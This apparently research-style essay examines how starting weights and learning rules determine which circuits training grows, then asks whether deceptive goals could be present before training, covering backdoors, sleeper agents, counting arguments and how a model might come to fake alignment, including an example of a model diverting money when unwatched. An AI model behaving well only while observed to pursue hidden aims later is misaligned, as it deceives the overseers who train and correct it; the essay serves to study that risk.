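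The targets can also change once the loss starts to fall, because the remaining errors differ from the original ones. A neuron that was badly placed for the first target may be well placed for the next and catch up. A more complex dataset also has more targets, so fewer neurons compete for each one and the gap between winners and losers is smaller. These effects should make the starting weights less informative about which circuits win in large networks that learn many things. This fits the pruning experiments in which large image classifiers settled on a solution only after some training.

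### Width and luck

Useful starting points are common in modular addition but rare in other tasks. Research on sparse parity, the product of k inputs out of n, had already treated luck as a resource that a network can trade for others. Edelman and colleagues proved that, for the hardest choice of the k inputs, the chance that gradient descent learns anything at all is at most about

2 × weights × steps × examples / (number of possible groups of k inputs)

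This leaves out logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs and k = 8, there are about 186 billion groups, so a network with 1,000 weights that trains for 1,000 steps on 1,000 examples has at most about a 1% chance of success. Doubling the number of weights, steps or examples doubles this limit but doesn't guarantee success.

A neuron can also start with only some of the right connections. If it reads two of four relevant inputs at initialization, training only has to add the other two. Edelman and colleagues proved that, in a network with enough neurons of this kind, a single training step can produce a subnetwork that approximately computes the product.

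Extra data, unlike extra width, did not always help in Edelman and colleagues' experiments. Some networks succeeded less often with more training examples, though wider ones did not. Wide networks also tended to do better on 16 real spreadsheet-style datasets, especially when training data were scarce. This suggests that parallel search among random neurons is useful beyond artificial puzzles, although the researchers describe these tests as preliminary.

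### When a slower circuit takes over

Another circuit sometimes replaces the first one to remove the training error. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking on sparse parity and described it as a competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises.

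The interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum tracked such a competition in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. The model memorised the training pairs within about 1,000 epochs. Its answers to new pairs stayed poor for several thousand more epochs, but a general circuit based on waves was growing during that time. They detected this circuit by deleting its waves from the model's output, which hurt performance on the training pairs increasingly as training continued. The general circuit had taken over completely by about epoch 13,000.

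It is not obvious why another circuit would grow if memorisation had already removed nearly all the error. Nanda's explanation is that weight decay always leaves a little error, which the general circuit can remove with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this could help a general circuit that was still too weak to be useful, since strengthening it would add weight. He thought the explanation would make sense only if training could weaken the memorised answers at the same time. Nanda replied that he thought this happens and found it surprising, but had not examined it closely.

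A many-part circuit can therefore overtake a simpler one that makes almost no mistakes in training, if the training method also favours small weights. The starting weights still matter, though. When He and colleagues trained their network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, each neuron's leading frequency had begun to stand out by the end of memorisation. Weight decay then removed most of the other frequencies, so the one that led early in each neuron generally stayed the strongest.

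### How the induction circuit gets started

The induction circuit is a harder test of these ideas because its two heads, one that records the previous token and one that uses these records to continue repeated text, are in different layers. Nanda and Lieberum considered three explanations of how training could begin to build a circuit like this:

- Lottery tickets: each layer of a random network is a mixture of many partial components, so its output mixes many faint circuits. SGD strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest.
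- A random walk: the weights drift until they happen to form a rough version of both heads, and gradient descent then improves it.
- Gradual evolution: one head is useful for some other reason and develops first, and the second head then builds on it.

Nanda and Lieberum tested the evolutionary explanation by training a transformer on random sequences in which one stretch appeared twice. There, the previous token gives no information about the next one, so a head that only looks back one position can't reduce the loss by itself. The model still learned to predict the repeated stretch. They did not check whether it formed the standard induction circuit, but one attention head can't solve this task alone, so at least two parts must have worked together. The evolutionary explanation may apply better to ordinary text, where the previous word does help to predict the next.

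They thought a random walk was unlikely to succeed alone, since working induction circuits occupy a very small region of weight space. In modular addition, the steady growth of the general circuit before the sudden improvement was also evidence against aimless drift. They concluded that lottery tickets were probably most of the explanation, and that the other two mechanisms contributed somewhat. For example, an induction head may be slightly useful when an earlier head attends equally to all previous tokens, because the average it passes on includes the token just before.

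Kokotajlo doubted that the lottery and random-walk explanations differ. In both, growth accelerates once weak versions of all the parts are in place. Nanda agreed that they are hard to tell apart, because a winning ticket at initialization looks much like one that forms by chance in the first 200 steps. His favourite evidence for the lottery explanation came from Eric Michaud, who studied a network trained on modular addition. After training, the network's representations of numbers form a circle when plotted along their two main directions. Michaud plotted the representations from initialization along the same two directions and found that they already looked roughly circular.

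That evidence fits what He and colleagues later showed about starting frequencies, but we can't infer much from it about the induction circuit. Nanda and Lieberum's example of the evenly attending head doesn't depend on luck, because it relies on the same built-in averaging that starts Muşat and colleagues' simplified circuit.

### What each head contributes

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues ran the most direct experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences. Each sequence had two labelled handwritten characters, followed by an unlabelled character of the same kind as one of them. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could only find the right label by matching the characters and copying the label. Its accuracy plateaued at 50% and later jumped to 99.99%.

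To find out which parts were waiting for which, Singh and colleagues supplied finished versions of some of them from the first step and let the model learn the rest. (The copying part moves the chosen label to the output.)

| Parts supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
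| The whole first-layer part | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first-layer part and copying | An almost smooth decline |
| Everything except copying | A smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the circuit has three interacting parts: the first-layer head, the matching step and the copying step. The model learns each part smoothly when the other two are already present, but when it has to learn all three together, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. They compared this with a loss based on the product of three lists of numbers, which has the same kind of saddle point as the two-number example. These experiments are much better evidence of a coordination barrier than Olsson and colleagues' tests of altered architectures. But they don't show where the first faint versions of the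 parts came from, because the researchers supplied finished parts.

Some of the parts were useful before the circuit was complete. At the plateau, the model chose between the two labels in the sequence instead of guessing among all five, so it could already copy labels to its output before it could identify the right one. The first-layer heads also lowered the loss directly early in training, but not at the end. This gives the evolutionary explanation some support, although those heads may have had a different function at first.

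The second layer had eight heads that could learn to match and copy. Singh and colleagues trained the model with each of these heads switched on alone, always starting from the same random weights. Every head learned the task, but at a different speed. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge, and the strongest, when all eight trained together. This suggests that the starting weights helped determine which head emerged first and became strongest. But the second head to emerge in the full model was among the slowest alone, so the rest of the order did not carry over.

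The winning head suppressed its competitors less completely than in Pinson's account. Several other heads also became induction heads, and when Singh and colleagues removed the strongest one after training, the rest kept accuracy at about 98%. Training with all eight heads was also slightly faster than training with any one alone, so more than one head contributed to learning even though one was sufficient.

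The induction circuit may need little help from the rest of the network to form. Muşat and colleagues describe their simplified transformer with 19 quantities, three of which make up the circuit. When they trained only those three, the circuit still emerged, slightly sooner than when they trained all 19.

In language models, the timing of induction heads seems to depend more on the data than on the size of the network. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation based on batch size and the length of the text sequences predicts when the heads form, whatever the size of the model. How often pairs of tokens recur, and how reliably the first token predicts the second, also strongly affect whether the heads form.

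If induction heads depended on very rare lucky starts, larger models should form them clearly earlier, because they have more candidate circuits. The finding by Aoyama and colleagues counts against such dependence. Luck could still play a smaller role, because in the product model a thousand times as many candidates would make a three-part circuit form only about 1.6 times faster.

Induction heads also don't need special data at the moment they suddenly appear. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training samples that contributed most to these heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. The heads continued to develop even with 95% of the samples masked during part of the period when they emerged. We would expect this under the product model, because most of the growth happens before it visibly affects the loss.

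### When the learning rule changes the winner

The way a network learns, and not only its starting weights, seems to affect which circuit wins. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They compared ordinary gradients and Adam with deep feedback control, a method in which a controller nudges the network's output towards the right answer and each layer learns from how its activity changes. The networks trained with ordinary gradients needed an average of 6.7 input frequencies to recover 95% of their full accuracy on new pairs, while those trained with feedback control needed 9.3.

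The two methods differ in many ways, so Sager and colleagues also made a single change to ordinary training. They rescaled each first-layer neuron's gradient to the same size without changing its direction. They measured the effective number of neurons, which is 256 if all the neurons have equally strong outgoing weights and 1 if a single neuron has all the strength. With the same starting weights and data, the change raised this number from about 154 to 254. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

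The strong and weak neurons separated late. When the ordinary network first fitted all its training examples, its effective number of neurons was still about 255. That number fell to about 150 to 170 only as the network learned to handle new pairs. In Pinson's networks, by contrast, the competition was largely settled before the loss fell.

Weight decay explains much of why some starting circuits win. In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained, a neuron stayed in use when its gradient was large compared with the effect of weight decay, and otherwise it shrank. When they adjusted only the decay on each neuron, almost all the neurons stayed in use. When they switched an ordinary network to equal gradients after it had learned the task, nearly all its neurons came back into use within about 300 epochs.

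Neurons left nearly unused after one task may help a network learn the next. Networks that had learned addition in the ordinary way then learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for those trained with equal gradients and 1,410 for new networks. Removing the nearly unused neurons before training on subtraction eliminated much of this advantage.

The effect in language models depends on the type of weight decay. In a model with 30 million weights, 24% of the hidden units were nearly unused when weight decay passed through Adam's rescaling, compared with 0.9% with AdamW, a common variant that applies the decay separately.

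These experiments show a limit to how much initialization can determine, but they do not show that the learning rule led to a different kind of solution. Sager and colleagues checked every learning rule that led to good accuracy on new pairs, and all of them produced the same wave-based method of addition. The number of neurons and frequencies the networks used varied with the learning rule.

With the same task and network, other learning rules never replaced the memorising solution with that method. Sign descent and two rules that send errors backwards through fixed random connections fitted all the training examples but still got almost every new pair wrong after 15,000 epochs.

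## Could deceptive goals be present before training begins?

If a network's starting weights affect which circuits training strengthens, one of those circuits could be deceptive. The alignment researcher Abram Demski set out an argument for this, based on the lottery ticket idea, in his post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021). The argument works only in a weak sense of "present", and training would not necessarily strengthen a circuit that is present in that sense. Still, it reveals a gap in safety plans that depend on the network having no deceptive circuits at the start. Deception could also form partway through training, from parts that training built for other reasons.

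### Demski's argument

Demski calls the actual training process T. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A clever enough designer could devise another process, T′, that produces nearly or exactly the same behaviour as T on T's examples, but harmful behaviour on some others.
2. If training works by selecting tickets, the ticket that lets T′ succeed is already in the network when training on T begins.
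3. That ticket performs well on T, so training on T gives no reason to reject it.
4. Training on T may therefore find the same ticket, and produce a network that behaves as if T′ had trained it.

Suppose a training process T rewards a model for keeping a company's accounts accurately. A second process, T′, could use all the same examples and add some in which no auditor is watching, where it rewards the model for moving money to an outside account. Both resulting models keep accurate accounts on T's examples, so nothing in T distinguishes them.

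Demski originally made the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis. He found the argument's conclusion "pretty silly" because the mere existence of T′ did not seem enough to make a model trained on T turn harmful. He was less sure of this by the time he published the post.

His conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. His practical test counts a system as deceptive if it appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour, which he notes amounts to generalising badly outside its training examples. A network could count as deceptive under this test without having a long-term aim or knowing anything about training.

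### Plans that assume an innocent start

Demski uses the argument against safety plans meant to keep a model away from deception one small step at a time. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction: the starting network is not deceptive, and no training step makes a non-deceptive network deceptive, so the final network is not deceptive either. One version aims to keep the model throughout training inside a "basin of corrigibility", a region of possible models that accept correction.

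Demski thinks most proposals deal mainly with the training steps and little with the starting point, perhaps because people assume that random weights can't be actively deceptive. He supposes that a big network is a large collection of hypotheses and that learning sorts through them. A network big enough to learn either honest or deceptive behaviour would then contain both hypotheses from the start, so a method that works only when no deception is present could never begin.

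Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that this does not rule out basins. A plan could tolerate a deceptive ticket that had not yet won, but it would need a buffer around the region where the ticket had won. Demski agreed that methods differ in how much deception they can tolerate, and said his point was that an argument of this kind has to address how much. A plan that relies on a model's honest reports about itself might tolerate very little, while one that only needs the deceptive part to be too weak to affect behaviour could tolerate much more.

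The demand for a defence of the starting point is reasonable even if the four-step argument fails, and that defence may be easy to give.

### What T′ can do

Good evidence supports the first step. The writer Gwern pointed Demski to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading examples to a training set. Each example might be an image with a small mark in one corner. The trained network then behaves normally until the mark, known as the trigger, appears. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) compares this to deception, where a model might detect whether it is in training and behave differently once it is not, so that the end of training would act as the trigger.

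A suitable T′ exists only if the model is flexible enough to match T on the training data and differ from it elsewhere. If the model is a straight line, y = ax + b, two training points fix both a and b, so no such T′ exists. A large network is far more flexible.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models this freedom as a mathematical game between an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour and a defender who tries to detect the trigger when it appears. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The VC dimension also governs how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class. But defence is possible only because the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger,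 and there is no reason to expect a deceptive model to respond to a random trigger.

None of this establishes that T would produce what T′ produces. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments, researchers deliberately trained language models to be deceptive and then tested whether safety training removed the behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, points out that this sidesteps the question of whether deception would have developed anyway. (He believes that it would, unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.)

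*Quarantine Sparsity Can Uncover the Trojan Attack Trigger for Free* (Chen, 2022) reports that pruning a poisoned image network can isolate a "winning Trojan lottery ticket", a subnetwork that keeps nearly all of the hidden behaviour but performs at chance level on ordinary images. This sounds much like Demski's ticket, but the network had already trained on poisoned data before it was pruned, so the result is not evidence that the behaviour was in the random weights.

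It also points to a problem with the third step. A poisoned network may have one circuit that handles ordinary inputs and another that acts only when the trigger appears. If the trigger circuit is inactive on all of T's examples, its weights receive no gradient from them. Training on T then neither removes nor builds the circuit, and weight decay would gradually shrink it.

With a deceptive goal, by contrast, the same aim would cause both the good behaviour in training and the harm later. Training on T could strengthen that aim if the aim already improved the behaviour. A ticket that training on T leaves unchanged is therefore not enough to support Demski's conclusion.

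### Did T′ find the ticket or make it?

A commenter on Demski's post suggested that T′ might create the deception, much as brainwashing might make a person violent on hearing a codeword while they react normally to everything else. If this is possible, the "ticket" is already inside that person today, but the ticket is just the person, who wouldn't become violent at the codeword without the brainwashing.

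Demski accepted that this objection fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would ease his concern. A winning ticket still changes a lot in training, so the same subnetwork could become harmless under T and harmful under T′. He thought the objection fitted less well with the tangent space hypothesis, in which the candidates are complete functions, so the function that T′ would select is a candidate from the start.

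But T would not necessarily select it, even if the linear approximation were exact. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the lists of derivatives for T's training examples, so T can move the weights only along combinations of those lists.

Consider a model with two weights, whose output starts at zero for every input. T has one example, with derivatives (1, 0) and a correct output of 1. The trigger input has derivatives (0.6, 0.8), and T′ also demands an output of −1 there. The results are:

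| Training process | Change in the two weights | Output on T's example | Output on the trigger input |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| T′ | 1 and −2 | 1 | −1 |

Both solutions fit T perfectly, but training on T's example never changes the second weight, so it can't reach the other solution. In a linear model, gradient descent goes to the fitting solution that requires the smallest overall change, not a random one. Training preserves whatever the random network computed in the directions it leaves unchanged, but there is no reason to expect skilled misbehaviour there. In any case, language models leave the tangent space of their random initialization very early in pretraining.

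The strong ticket theorems support the second step in the sense that a large enough random network contains any small deceptive circuit under some mask. But the mask supplies most of the information, and the harmful examples in T′ could do the same. Training on T can find the circuit only if T's own gradient strengthens it. The last step of Demski's argument therefore requires the circuit to be present in a much stronger sense than the theorems establish for the second step.

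Research on subliminal learning doesn't show that goals are present before training. In these experiments, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output, even when the output appears unrelated to the trait. This happens only if the two models share the same initialization. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* tentatively suggests that lottery tickets might help explain it. However, the teacher already has the trait when it generates the data. The result suggests that networks with the same initialization store traits in compatible ways, which could be true even if neither network started with the trait.

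### Why faint deception may not grow

Shimi's other objection was that a model must be fairly good at deception before training will reinforce it. The usual reason for expecting reinforcement is that making a deceptive model less deceptive would raise its loss. This is true of a model whose good performance depends on deceiving, but not of one with a tiny deceptive part. Shimi expected training to find small updates to the latter that lower the loss without increasing the deception, and perhaps while reducing it. He compared this with friends who are so bad at lying that it isn't worth trying.

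The product model of circuit growth supports him, since a circuit with several faint parts grows slowly and can lose to a simpler rival.

Training may work against a weak long-term goal early on. Carlsmith points out that before a model knows it is in training, such a goal leads it to waste effort on results that the reward doesn't measure.

We can add this cost to the two-part example. Let a be the strength of the long-term aim, b the model's awareness that it is in training, and λ the cost of the aim. Then a changes at the rate

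da/dt = b(1 − ab) − λ

If a and b are both 0.01 and λ is 0.03, the aim shrinks at a rate of about 0.02. If awareness has already grown to 0.5 because it is useful for other tasks, the same aim grows at a rate of about 0.47. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same part can be a disadvantage early in training and an advantage later. A deceptive goal that was faintly present at initialization would have to survive the early period.

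Developers could deliberately train against long-term goals before a model understands its situation. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has learned to want gold coins over all time. Developers can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it to refuse. Once the model understands training, it may refuse the trade to protect its goal, so the test no longer works as intended.

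### Counting deceptive tickets

Another objection to Demski's argument is that, even if deceptive tickets exist, harmless ones may outnumber them. The network as a whole would then behave well, even though the deceptive tickets score equally well. Demski thought this could be a good defence of the starting point if harmless tickets were numerous enough under a particular plan. But it would not work for a method that assumes there is no deception at all.

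Daniel Kokotajlo used a similar count to reach the opposite conclusion. In the tangent space version, as he described it, training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks at random from the rest, so a deceptive ticket with a perfect score is as likely to be picked as any other that remains. He thought that deceptive tickets with perfect scores should outnumber aligned ones, so the usual outcome would be deception. The commenter who compared random networks to rocks also questioned the assumption that deceptive tickets are more numerous.

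In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger used an analogy from Buck Shlegeris to argue that there are more possible deceptive models than aligned ones. In the analogy, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has exactly God's values, and there is essentially only one way to have those. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and there are several ways to want that. Blaise Pascal, who corresponds to a deceptive model, follows it because he fears hell, and he could care about anything else. There are therefore far more possible Pascals than Luthers or Jesuses.

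Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but doubts that a count of models translates directly into a probability. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but people can still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He supposes there are 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive goals for every one that is not. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

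Both figures are illustrative, and the extra steps help only if something in training favours the honest model. Equal scores on T would not favour it. Hubinger and Carlsmith both suggest that the honest model may have an advantage because a deceptive model must do some additional reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its goal.

A simpler problem with random selection among perfect scorers is that networks trained that way could not generalise. Suppose T leaves ten yes-or-no questions open and the network has an equal number of tickets for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. A ticket chosen at random would answer five questions correctly on average, and would get all ten right about one time in a thousand. Trained networks do much better on new examples, so training must strongly favour some tickets over others that fit the training data equally well.

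Defenders of the counting argument can say that the preference is for simplicity. Hubinger assumes that every candidate needs the same understanding of the world and the same ability to plan, so the candidates differ only in their goals. An aligned model has to specify all of a complicated intended goal, while a deceptive one can have the simplest long-term goal available. But giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions is a substantial assumption about training, and critics doubt that reasoning about the length of computer programs applies to neural networks. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a deceptive model's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

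Hubinger also cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues on how often gradient descent finds a particular solution. They compared this with how often the same solution turns up when weights are drawn at random and only the networks that fit the data are kept. The two probabilities were fairly similar. If this also holds for large models, the relevant number is the share of random weight settings fitting T that are deceptive, which can't be found by counting possible goals. Even a large share would not mean that a particular random network held a deceptive circuit before training.

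Carlsmith keeps a weaker version of the argument, which he admits is informal. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to be deceptive and still perform well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to expect training to avoid it. This is a reasonable concern about trained models but a much weaker one about tickets, because Hubinger's candidates already have a model of the world and of what their developers want, which a random network lacks.

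### When the order of learning matters

Hubinger also describes how deception might arise in a network that starts with none. Early in training, the model learns proxies, which are simple goals that usually lead to reward. For example, "go right" is a proxy in a game where the coin is always at the right edge of the screen. The model also learns about the world. Improving either the proxies or this knowledge brings diminishing returns, so training should improve both together. The model is therefore likely to learn about the training process before its proxies match the intended goal.

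At that point, the model has more information about what its developers want than its proxies reflect, and training can improve its performance by using this information. Training can either replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's representation of the intended goal or turn them into long-term goals, so that the model behaves well in order to pursue them later.

Hubinger thinks the long-term goals are easier to reach. A pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother, and training has to correct each mistake. A deceptive model corrects such mistakes itself as soon as it learns what training rewards. It then earns the same reward whether its goal is coins, stamps or paperclips, so training does little to change that goal.

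This account doesn't need a deceptive ticket at initialization, but it does need an easy route from a short-term proxy to a long-term goal. Carlsmith's objection that gradient descent responds only to the benefits of tiny changes applies to that route. Carlsmith adds that Hubinger's route looks short partly because Hubinger treats the goal as separate from the rest of the model. If the goal is instead spread across many habits, impulses and patterns of attention, which short-term tasks have also shaped, training may have to alter most of them.

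A nearby honest goal may then be easier to reach than a deceptive one. Carlsmith imagines a model that should collect gold coins but has learned to collect round gold objects. Teaching it to ignore the objects that are not coins could take less work than making it care about the distant future. But there are many possible deceptive goals, and the closest might be nearer to the model's current goal than the honest one is.

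Critics of Hubinger's account expect the model to understand the intended goal before it acquires long-term aims. They consider this order safer because any conflict between the model's goal and the intended one would lower its reward before it had a reason to hide the difference, so training could correct the goal directly. A model might also pursue a mistaken idea of what developers want. It can't deceive them about the mistake if it doesn't know it has made one, and to be deceptive it would need separate concepts of its own goal and theirs.

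The critics also stress that a deceptive model's goal would have to extend beyond the end of training, because otherwise pretending to have the intended goal would never help the model achieve its own.

Views on the risk differ widely. Hubinger considers deception the default outcome of machine learning. Carlsmith gives about a 25% chance that a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods would be behaving well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. At least one critic who emphasises the order of learning puts the chance of deception below 1%. Nobody has yet observed the full sequence of learning in enough detail to know which order is typical, and developers can change the order, for example by training models on long tasks.

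Carlsmith also describes a route that combines gradual building with selection. A long-term curiosity drive might arise by chance among a model's many drives and lead to a small amount of deceptive reasoning. Once that reasoning works, training can gradually increase its influence, because each increase raises the reward. He compares this, in passing, to the lottery ticket idea that networks try many things at once and strengthen whatever works best.

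In this version, the tickets are parts of a partly trained network, which already has aims, plans and some knowledge of its situation. That makes it much easier to see how a weak deceptive circuit could receive a gradient of its own. A safety plan based on small steps would then need evidence both that random weights are harmless and that the model was still free of deception when it first became capable of it.

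## What changes when training starts from a pretrained model?

Developers train a language model in stages, and only the first starts from random weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The later stages shape a model's goals the most, and by then the network already contains many working circuits. A circuit that would take a very long time to form in a random network may need only a small adjustment in a pretrained one.

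### The waiting time from a stronger start

In the product model of circuit growth, a four-part circuit takes about (1/ε² − 1)/2 units of time to form if each part starts at strength ε. This is about 5,000 units when ε is 0.01 and 1.5 units when ε is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, these times correspond to about 50,000 and 15 training steps.

A circuit also competes better with a simpler heuristic when its parts start out stronger. Suppose a one-part heuristic starts at zero and can remove the same error as the circuit. If the circuit's parts start at 0.01, the circuit ends up producing about a hundred-millionth of the output. If they start at 0.5, they grow to about 0.65 by the time the error is gone, and the circuit produces about 18% of the output.

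The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and there is no reason to expect pretraining to strengthen every part of every circuit equally. But one weak part makes little difference if the others are strong. With three parts at 0.5 and the fourth at 0.01, the gradient on the fourth is 0.125, compared with 0.000001 when all four are weak. With no rival, the circuit forms in about 3.4 units of time.

### Better models close to the pretrained one

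If later training mostly strengthens existing parts, small changes to a pretrained model's weights should often be enough to improve it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The share of altered models that beat the original by at least a given margin rose steadily with model size.

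Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method. In one test, they tried 5,000 random changes, kept those that scored best on the training examples and had the resulting models vote on each answer. With 50 models voting, this mostly matched or beat standard RL methods given the same training compute, on tasks including maths, coding and chemistry. The comparison somewhat favours guessing, because some of the RL-trained models had only one attempt at each question. Gan and Isola attribute part of the improvement to better-formatted answers, though they found the same for some of the standard methods.

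Choosing among random changes adds very little information about a task. Specifying one change out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and specifying 50 of them takes about 400 bits, roughly as much as 50 characters of text. Any new skill in the altered models must therefore come almost entirely from the pretrained weights. By contrast, a mask on a random network can supply up to one bit per weight.

In a small experiment, Gan and Isola made 1,000 random changes to a simple network that predicts how a curve continues. When the network had random weights, the changes barely affected its predictions. When it had been pretrained on several types of curve, the changed versions produced many different continuations, some close to the right one. When it had been pretrained only on straight lines, it already predicted lines almost perfectly, but the changed versions all behaved much alike. A wide range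 of abilities near a pretrained network therefore seems to depend on varied pretraining data.

### What reinforcement learning changes

RL often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of RL, finished with 86% of its weights unchanged.

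They then ran a test similar to the lottery ticket experiments. They retrained the pre-RL model on the same data, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. In two tests, every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the first run. One of the retrained models scored 72.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run.

The mask in this test came from the end of training, as it does for winning tickets, so the test doesn't show that the subnetwork was special beforehand. Repeating RL with a different random seed gives better evidence. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The pretrained model therefore partly determines which weights RL changes.

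Mukherjee and colleagues think few weights change mainly because the model trains on answers close to those it would already write. The weights' low numerical precision may also hide some very small changes. The changed weights are spread across nearly every layer, so they don't form a compact circuit.

Comparisons of models before and after RL give more direct evidence that RL amplifies existing abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL-trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one of these benchmarks, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had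 128 attempts.

Sampling a model many times can reveal an ability that it has but rarely uses. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. RL can make the model solve that problem much more often. But it also concentrates the model on fewer approaches, so the model can lose others that occasionally solved different problems.

A base model might also reach some right answers by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one maths collection, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

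### Can later training add something new?

RL can only reinforce answers that a model sometimes produces, but the set of such answers can grow during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. For example, practice on easier problems might raise the chance of solving a hard one from almost zero to 1%, and RL could then reinforce that solution too. Similarly, networks learn targets with useful intermediate steps far more easily than a bare product of the same inputs.

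The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may also depend on how developers set up RL. *MS-TTRL* (2026) describes later studies that found the same pattern and newer methods designed to prevent it. Some reward a model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, and others discourage it from relying on only a few lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger training runs and longer interactions with an environment might lead to new abilities.

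*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that RL now uses at least as much compute as pretraining, with very different data. A model's character after supervised fine-tuning may therefore also change a great deal during RL.

Training runs that start from the same pretrained model can also produce very different models. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) ran RL 60 times on a language model with 2 billion weights. All the runs used the same prompts in the same order, but the model chose the reward for its own answers. Before training, it always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another learned to praise its own answers.

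This was a toy project whose rewards left the outcome unusually open, but it shows that a pretrained model can contain many possible characters without determining which one RL will strengthen. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes one way that small initial differences can matter. In "rich-get-richer dynamics", a behaviour that is slightly more common at first gets more reinforcement and so becomes even more common.

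### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning gives more evidence that later training depends on inherited structure. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

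The linear approximation shows why a shared start matters. Let Δ be the changes that separate the teacher's weights from the student's, and let gₓ be the list of derivatives of the output for input x. For small changes, the teacher's output on x differs from the student's by gₓ · Δ. When the student learns to imitate the teacher, gradient descent changes its weights in the direction

Σ (gₓ · Δ) gₓ

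where the sum runs over the training inputs. The dot product of this direction with Δ is the sum of (gₓ · Δ)², which cannot be negative. The first small step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs they use. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step.

A model with two weights can show how the whole trait might pass from teacher to student. Suppose only the second weight affects the answer to a question about animals, and the teacher acquired its trait when that weight rose by 1. The output's derivatives with respect to the two weights are (1, 0.2) on one number prompt and (−1, 0.2) on another, so the teacher's output on each has risen by 0.2. To match both outputs, the student must leave its first weight unchanged and raise its second by 1. It then has the trait, although it trained only on numbers. If the student had started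 from different weights than the teacher, its derivatives would differ, and imitating the same outputs could have a different effect.

In these language model experiments, the teacher and student share a pretrained model, not just a random start. The results suggest that its weights link behaviours that look unrelated, and that fine-tuning can act through those links. But the researchers gave the teacher its trait, and a fondness for cats is much simpler than a goal with several coordinated parts.

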